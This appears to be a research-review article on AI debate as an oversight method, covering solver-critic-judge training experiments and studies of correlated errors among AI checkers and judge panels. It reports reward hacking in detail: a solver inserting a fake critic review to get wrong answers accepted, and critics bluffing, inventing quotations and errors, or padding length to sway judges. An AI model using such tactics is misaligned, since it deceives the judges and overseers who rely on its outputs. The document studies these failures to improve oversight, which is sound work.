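A single model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote solutions as the solver and replied to them as the critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged throughout. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them alone. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

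The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then made each role more likely to produce outputs that earned high rewards. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure progress, because they wanted a method for tasks without an answer key.

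Using one model for both roles takes half the memory of two separate models, but Kenton and colleagues say that learning one role may interfere with learning the other. The solver and critic may also share blind spots, which the experiment didn't measure.

For comparison, the researchers trained one solver with the same judge but no critic. They trained another on the true answers to estimate the best result they could expect.

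### How a solver learns to fool the judge

Reward hacking here means the solver learns to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward rises while its answers stop improving or get worse. Kenton and colleagues tracked reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge is always right and about 0 when its verdicts are no better than chance.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 10 of the 25 wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.58. If the solver learns to make wrong solutions more convincing and the judge accepts 20 of them, the coefficient drops to 0.19. The judge is still right 75% of the time, but it rejects only 5 of the 25 wrong solutions.

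Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The solver began to write comments as if they came from the judge or a nonexistent critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One problem concerned a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The question was how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gave 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some of the other letters before it arrives, so the correct count is 704. The solver's text included an imaginary review by the critic: "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws."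 The judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted the answer. The solver had learned that it could give a wrong answer with a made-up report of a check and still earn the reward.

### What the critic added

On problems kept out of training, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. When trained on the true answers, it reached 77.3%. The critic closed about 45% of that gap ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)).

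Two percentage points is a small gain. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one. The judge's verdicts also remained informative for much longer with a critic. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so doesn't know when to stop training.

The solver trained against a critic stopped making up reviews, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. When the DeepMind researchers matched solvers and critics from nearby stages of training, they saw no clear cycles. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the solver at about 40%.

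Part of the delay in reward hacking may be due to slower learning. For stability, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver's solutions. After the same number of steps, that solver had probably changed less than the one with no critic. It is less clear that slower learning explains the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistical comparison is somewhat overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

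### How a critic learns to fool the judge

In early runs with no limit on length, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. It exploited the judge's tendency to favour long arguments. If the solver was right on most problems, as it was in the main experiment, most of those wins were against correct answers. Such a critic is useless for training a solver, because the solver loses whether its answer is right or wrong.

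The earlier checking model helps to explain this. Suppose a sound objection wins a share s of the judge's votes and an unfounded one wins a share u. A critic that never checks can always bluff and collect u. A critic that checks finds a real flaw with probability p × d and collects s, and it can still bluff the rest of the time. Checking is therefore worth

p × d × (s − u)

Checking adds 0.19 to the critic's average reward if 30% of solutions are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and a sound objection wins 90% of the judge's votes while a bluff wins 10%. If a bluff wins 80% instead, checking adds only 0.02. If the judge can't tell sound objections from bluffs, checking adds nothing, however much the critic values winning.

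Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer ones. They think judge hacking is "the default outcome" of debate training without some restriction on the players. But a short limit also keeps a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. With a 150-word limit, the critic already used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, although the solver's accuracy held steady.

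The critic's instructions affected its behavior much less than the reward did. One prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Another told it never to suggest that a solution was correct, and to direct the judge to the most doubtful part if it couldn't find an error. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way. They rarely conceded, though they often had at first.

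The reward formula encourages the critic to object even when a solution is correct. Conceding to a correct solution earns it close to nothing, while a weak objection that sways just one of eight votes earns 0.125. Training the critic to win therefore discourages it from agreeing without checking, but also from agreeing after a careful check. Once a critic objects to nearly everything, the judge can learn very little from the fact that it objects.

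The judge then has to rely on what the critic says. Some of the trained critic's objections correctly identified steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers, and these won a few votes but rarely a majority. Even a correct objection could mislead the judge, because the verdict depended on the final answer, and a solution with a gap in its reasoning may still reach the right one. The judge might have to solve the whole problem to decide, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

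Two published transcripts show how similar valid and unfounded objections can look. In one, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the solver's figure relied on an impossible case, because an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution in that case. The judge worked through the objection, confirmed it and ruled for the critic.

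In the other example, the solver had correctly found both values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge reworked the algebra and rejected the objection. In both critiques, the critic claimed a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions. Its tone was the same for the real error and the invented one, so the judge had to check the work to tell them apart.

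### What happened before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics before a judge that could not reason step by step and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic's reward was still 1 − r, but it now relied mainly on bluffs, which easily persuaded the judge. It often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes, which are easy to show to a judge that can't follow the mathematics.

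This comparison is the experiment's most direct evidence on diligence. With the type of model, the kind of problem and the reward rule unchanged, weakening the judge was enough to move the critic from skipped steps to fabricated quotations.

When the solver could rebut the critic, the weak judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with a critic and the normal judge. However, the solver also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in its rebuttals. Early tests with the normal judge found no benefit from a rebuttal. Redirect examination plays a role similar to the rebuttal's in Fluet and Lanzi's model.

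The researchers tried telling the players to mislead the judge. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because correct answers were an easier way to win. With the weak judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors despite training, because dishonesty was an easy way for it to win.

The judge's ability matters in the same way when there is no critic. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against several fixed judges. Late in training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the smallest solver's wrong answers, while a related judge with 7 billion accepted 47%. Across 12 pairings of solver and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less by the end (rank correlation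 −0.69, with a wide margin of error).

Even the better judge missed simple mistakes. It accepted a solution that correctly worked out how many pictures each of three children had drawn, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Wang found that the judge's reward never raised the solver's accuracy by more than four percentage points in any pairing, even though the judges approved more and more answers.

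### A critic that could tell but not convince

A critic might bluff because it can't find the errors. To test this, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and used the true answers to reward the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well. The model could therefore learn to judge solutions, even though rewarding it for winning had not made it judge them honestly.

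They then rewarded the critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, so that it had to defend correct solutions and attack wrong ones. The critic's reward rose only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or may have changed its verdict too rarely, but they didn't examine the transcripts to find out.

The critic could learn to find errors, but it gained little from exposing them because the judge often failed to act on its criticism, as in Glen Woodall's trial. Improving the critic alone can't fix this problem.

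### Why similar experiments gave different results

At about the same time, another team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and critic. Kenton and colleagues compare this experiment with their own. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rejected more and more correct answers. In a version with more turns, the critic learned to agree with the solver at first and then attack in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

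The solver could improve while the judge got worse because a solver learns from differences in reward, and those can remain even when the judge is harsh. If the judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a correct answer still gets four times the reward of a wrong one on average. A developer who needs only a better solver might tolerate a worse judge, but a system like doubly-efficient debate would fail with one, because its users rely on the critic's objections after training.

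Kenton and colleagues note that the other team's problems were already easy for the model, and think this is why the team limited how long the model could reason. Easy problems also weaken the incentive to check, because when few solutions are wrong (p is small), a critic has to attack correct ones to win. The judges differed too, and the other team set no limit on critiques as tight as 150 words. The two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest, because the DeepMind critic also started bluffing when the judge was weak, and won by writing longer critiques when their length wasn't limited.

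In the other team's experiments, a stronger judge delayed the problem but didn't remove it. With the original Qwen model as judge, verdicts were almost perfect at the start, but the judge rejected more correct answers as training went on. The team reported only one run of each version, but the result suggests that a judge's accuracy before training doesn't reliably predict how accurate it will be against a critic that learns from every verdict.

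The research group Arcadia Alignment found in 2026 that adding a critic often helped, but optimizing the critic to win added almost nothing. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. It then used the judge's scores to estimate, without training any models, what a solver or critic would do if it favoured its most successful outputs. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic on 28 questions about programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs.

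On programming questions, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best made the solver less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic, told to argue against every solution and never concede, largely prevented this. Selecting the best of ten critiques made no clear further difference, though the error margins are too wide to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

This seems to contradict the DeepMind paper, where critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than no critic in early runs. The methods may account for the difference. Choosing among samples can only select arguments that a model already produces, and it treats each question separately. Training can teach a solver one trick that works on every question, such as the imaginary review, and a critic may have to learn to counter it. Arcadia Alignment also turned off its critics' step-by-step reasoning to save money.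 The critics often raised several false flaws before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them.

One of the group's programming examples shows that optimizing for victory can select a critic whose own calculation is wrong. The program used a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a branching network. For a walker who starts in the middle of three points in a row and has to visit both ends, the true average is five steps, but the formula gives six. One critic also calculated six and concluded that the formula was right in this case. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic miscalculated the average as four and declared the formula wrong, and the judge lowered the program's chance to zero.

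Both critics had miscalculated. The second reached the right verdict, and the selection method favoured it, but its counterexample would have failed if the judge had worked out the true average. Optimization helped on five of the ten programming questions, mostly by selecting critiques with a numerical counterexample. It made the solver less accurate on a question where even the best critics couldn't find one.

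### Rewarding something other than victory

Researchers can also reward a critic for being right instead of for winning, but that doesn't guarantee a proper check either. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes an AI verifier rewarded for giving mathematical proofs the same scores as human experts. The verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the correct low score and inventing the faults. The developers therefore trained a second checker to test whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and included its assessment in the verifier's reward.

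In the expression p × d × (s − u), this lowers u, the reward for an unfounded objection. But it requires expert scores for training, and debate is meant for work that experts can't easily score.

For writing and other tasks with no single correct answer, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critic for identifying a real weakness that the writer then acts on to improve the work. The critic gets no reward for defeating the writer. But an AI judge decides whether the weakness is real, so the critic could be rewarded for an invented one if the judge accepted it.

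## How often different AI models make the same mistake

Training can reinforce a critic for exposing an error only if the critic sometimes finds that error. If the solver and the critic both treat a false claim as true, the critic won't attack it and so is never rewarded for doing so. A critic that objects to everything will object to this claim too, but it can't identify the error for the judge. Opposed incentives therefore help only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

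Software engineers faced this problem long before AI debate. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same task, and a voter compares the outputs and selects the majority result. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Comparing outputs can't catch a mistake that all the programs make on the same input, so the method's promised reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

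Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

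Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect such a line from the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the second case. The shared faults in Knight and Leveson's first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked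 the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They varied the coding agent, the underlying model and the programming language. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

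The most common mistake was in checking whether a circle of a given size can contain three points, which partly determines the launch decision. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which may be much larger than necessary. If two points are 10 units apart and the third lies one unit above the midpoint between them, the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them. Programs in all three languages made this mistake.

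Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of all the failures came from one bad program, which the others could outvote. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, apparently because at least two of their three programs shared the circle mistake.

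### From error rates to false agreement

The same reasoning applies to two AI checkers that each judge whether a claim is true. False agreement occurs when both accept the same false claim, so neither objects. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that the frequency of false agreement depends on how often each checker is wrong and on the correlation between their errors, ρ.

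Let p1 and p2 be the shares of false claims that each checker accepts. If their errors are independent, both accept a false claim with probability p1p2. If their errors tend to coincide, the probability rises above p1p2 by an amount called the covariance. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two errors, which are √(p1(1−p1)) and √(p2(1−p2)). The rate of false agreement, FA, is therefore

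FA = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1))√(p2(1−p2))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, the rate at which both accept a false claim (FA) would be 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.26, FA is 0.005 + 0.26 × 0.065, or 2.2%, where 0.065 is the product of the two standard deviations, 0.300 and 0.218. The last column of the table shows the share of the better checker's errors that the other would expose by disagreeing, which is 1 − FA/0.05.

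| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Better checker's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5.0% | 0% |

Out of 1,000 false claims, the better checker accepts 50. The other checker would catch 45 of those if their errors were independent, but only about 21 if the correlation were 0.36. A correlation that sounds modest can therefore halve the number of errors the other checker catches. The correlation can't exceed 0.69 here, because the two can't share more errors than the better checker makes.

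False agreement depends on the checkers' accuracy as well as their independence. If the weaker checker's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and the correlation stays at 0.36, false agreement drops from 2.9% to 2.0%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 without improving the weaker checker would reduce false agreement slightly less.

The formula covers only false claims, not unfounded objections to true ones. A justified objection offers protection only if the judge acts on it.

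### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used five datasets, ranging from simple factual statements to popular misconceptions and film reviews. Each model judged the claims separately, and the researchers recorded its yes-or-no answers. They also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

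For one type of probe, the table shows an average correlation of 0.36 between two models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Choosing a second model from another family is a common precaution against shared errors, and it did lower the correlation, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

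The benefit is smaller than in the worked example because these readers made many more errors. When both checkers are wrong about a fifth of the time, they often accept the same false claim by coincidence, and a lower correlation can't prevent that. Two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without those two models, mixed pairs had a false-agreement rate about one point lower with the first type of probe and no lower with the second.

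False-agreement rates varied far more than this between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn much more from testing a particular pair on relevant claims than from knowing that the models came from different companies.

Reading a model's activations with a probe instead of using its written answers also reduced false agreement, from 13.3% to 9.1% after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes. The whole improvement came from greater accuracy, since the errors of two probes were at least as correlated as those of two written answers.

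### A test that needs no answer key

Checkers are needed when nobody already knows which claims are false, but that is also when it's hard to measure how often they agree on a false one. Gorbett and colleagues get around part of this problem by using pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same error, which can be counted without knowing the right answer.

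Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The test detects only those 6, so it shows that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%, while the actual rate is 10%.

In the other 4 pairs, a model has accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A flip is consistent and looks the same as a correct answer to anyone who doesn't know which claim is true. They prove that no statistic based only on the models' verdicts can raise the minimum further without extra assumptions.

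On three of the datasets, after the same adjustment for yes-answers, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the test could establish a minimum of only 2% to 11%. The test finds fewer false claims when a model is more consistent. This is a drawback for AI debate, where an opponent can easily attack a contradiction. Training would probably teach debaters to avoid contradictions, even when arguing for something false.

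Confidence can help a supervisor find some of the remaining errors. The researchers took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. About 23% of the lowest tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. A supervisor with time to review only some of the claims could start with that tenth, but would still miss any error that both probes were confident about.

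### Shared errors among more capable models

Unlike true-or-false claims, multiple-choice questions have several wrong answers, so researchers can see whether two models that are both wrong choose the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using the published answers from two leaderboards. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

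Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and architectures. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the models.

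Random choice is a low baseline, because test writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the pattern. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both count as wrong. Accurate models make few real errors, so these cases would make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Their score measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so high raw agreement doesn't show that their mistakes are related. The score also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. The researchers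 sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the increase.

Shared errors also distort an AI judge's verdicts. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others and found that this overrated the models less accurate than the marker, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the marker had given the same one. Goel and colleagues report that a large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. In a debate, a judge like this might accept a false claim even if the critic could tell that it was false.

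### How many opinions a panel contains

Some developers ask several AI judges to vote. If their errors are correlated, each additional judge adds less information than the one before. The average of n independent errors has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance of one error. With an average correlation of ρ, the variance is (v/n) × (1 + (n−1)ρ). A panel of n correlated judges is therefore worth

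n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, to choose the better of two responses. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206. The formula for the effective number of independent judges gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5, which matches the number the paper reports.

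In the same study, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

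The last column of the table is 1/ρ, the value the formula approaches as more judges with the same average correlation join the panel.

| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
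| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If equally accurate judges had made their errors independently, their unanimous votes would have been right 99.99% of the time. The test counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and those people often disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may have been reasonable readings.

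Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also make people falsely confident that one AI system is better than another. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every vote found a statistically significant difference, but a test that counted each question once did not.

A panel equivalent to more independent judges can still be less accurate. The five open-weight models with one prompt each were equivalent to 2.8 independent judges on one set of questions, and their majority was right 71% of the time. The three frontier models were equivalent to only 1.4, but their majority was right 93% of the time.

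### From separate judgments to debate

In all of these studies, the models judged the same material separately. A debater, by contrast, sees the other side's argument, is told to look for faults, and may earn a reward for refuting it. This could make shared errors rarer, because a model looking for flaws might find one it missed when simply asked whether a claim was true. It could also make them more common, because a model that reads a persuasive argument may adopt its mistakes.

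Both effects may have occurred in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the proposer and critic were copies of one model. The Gemini critic caught most of the wrong answers its copy gave, and DeepMind's trained critic also found real errors made by a solver with the same weights. But the critics that adopted a proposer's misreading of the problem might not have misread it on their own.

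Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested opposing roles more directly. An advocate quotes passages relevant to a claim. A challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications without seeing the advocate's reply. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without knowing who proposed it or why. Ordinary code derives a verdict from the remaining findings, or abstains.

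In an earlier trial, the researchers gave every role to the same small model. The procedure reached a verdict on 50 of 100 claims and was wrong on 22 of those. The model also got all 22 wrong when it judged them on its own. The procedure corrected three of the model's other errors, but two of those corrections relied on faulty reasoning.

The main experiment used 300 claims and varied the models. Replacing the Qwen auditor with a Gemma model made the verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent of the original judge's. In another version, the advocate, challenger and auditor were models from three different families, and 77% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 79% when one Qwen model filled every role. Using the procedure's verdicts to override a single small judge raised the number of correct answers from 186 to 195. Running that judge five times and taking the majority answer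 raised it to 196.

These results suggest that telling a model to look for counter-evidence does little to help it find errors it would otherwise miss. However, the challenger couldn't respond to the advocate, and neither was rewarded for winning.

When models reply to one another, they may lead each other into errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small Qwen model criticized one another's verdicts. When their first verdicts differed, wrong arguments led a correct copy to change its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. Mixing different models didn't prevent this. The best mixed group was right 84.5% of the time, while its strongest member alone was right 87.8%. A critic that is free to agree can be swayed in this way, unlike a debater with an assigned side.

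None of these experiments has the same models judge the same claims separately and then as opponents with something to win. That comparison would show how much competing changes the correlation between their errors. Goel and colleagues list debate among the methods that still need such a study, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work than when both judge fixed claims. For now, a correlation measured on separate judgments is only a rough guide to how a pair of debaters will perform.

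### Making the second check different

Combining strong and weak models reduces shared errors more reliably than combining models from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the errors of frontier judges and those of open-weight judges was only 0.07. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight judges raised that number to 3.8.

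Pairing a frontier judge with a weaker open-weight one makes shared errors less common but disagreements much more common. The frontier judges (GPT, Claude and Grok) were wrong about 8% of the time and the open-weight ones about 34%. By the false-agreement formula, two frontier judges would both be wrong on about 4.8% of questions and disagree on 6%, while a mixed pair would both be wrong on about 3.6% and disagree on 35%. Most of the mixed pair's disagreements would be errors by the weaker judge, and someone would have to resolve them. In a vote, those errors can outweigh the benefit of having fewer shared ones. The mixed panel was less accurate than the three frontier judges on one dataset (91.5% compared with 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

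Using a judge with a different design may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two classifiers that output only probabilities, with no written reasoning. When one of them, Jev, made its most confident errors, ordinary AI judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Some of this overlap may come from how the researchers defined an error. On most of the rating scales, Jev and the ordinary judges all gave lower scores than human raters did, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions.

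Giving each side different information can prevent shared errors that changing the model doesn't. If two programmers work from the same faulty specification, both programs will contain the fault. Knight and Leveson describe a project that avoided this by writing two independent specifications and comparing them mathematically before anyone wrote a program. Another project used three specifications in three languages, but the same person wrote all of them, so they could still contain the same misunderstanding. In the Mayfield case, the Spanish police identified the right man because, unlike Mayfield's expert, they had his fingerprints on file.

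Debaters could similarly receive different documents, or one could work from the raw data and the other from a summary. The laboratory trials by Block and colleagues suggest that a clue to what the other side is hiding would help. The AI experiments described here did not test this remedy, because both sides always had the same evidence. Letting a model search more is not the same as giving it different information. In their earlier trial, Pavlíček and colleagues let a model search for more sources and judge each claim again, and it was right on exactly the same claims as before. The same model had chosen what to look for and how to interpret what it found.

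Tools can give a result that doesn't depend on either model's judgment. A program that counted the points for n = 4 in the "Blocked Points" problem would have shown that the formula the proposer, critic and judge all accepted was wrong. A search of a legal database would have revealed the fabricated quotations that several AI tools missed in the *Noland* appeal. According to research reviewed by Pavlíček and colleagues, models seldom improve their answers just by reconsidering them, but do better with reliable outside feedback.

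How much a tool helps depends on what the model uses it to check. Pavlíček and colleagues used code to confirm that every quotation appeared in its source. This rules out invented quotations, but a real quotation may still not support the claim it is cited for.

Running code has a similar limit. All the AI-written programs with the circle mistake had passed 200 random tests. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 tests. Someone who suspected the mistake could have found it with a single set of three nearly aligned points, but a checker with the same blind spot has no particular reason to try one. Even if it did, it would need the right answer to compare with the program's output. If it calculated that answer with the same wrong method, the program would pass. The expected answer has to come from somewhere else, such as a slower method that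 tries every possibility.
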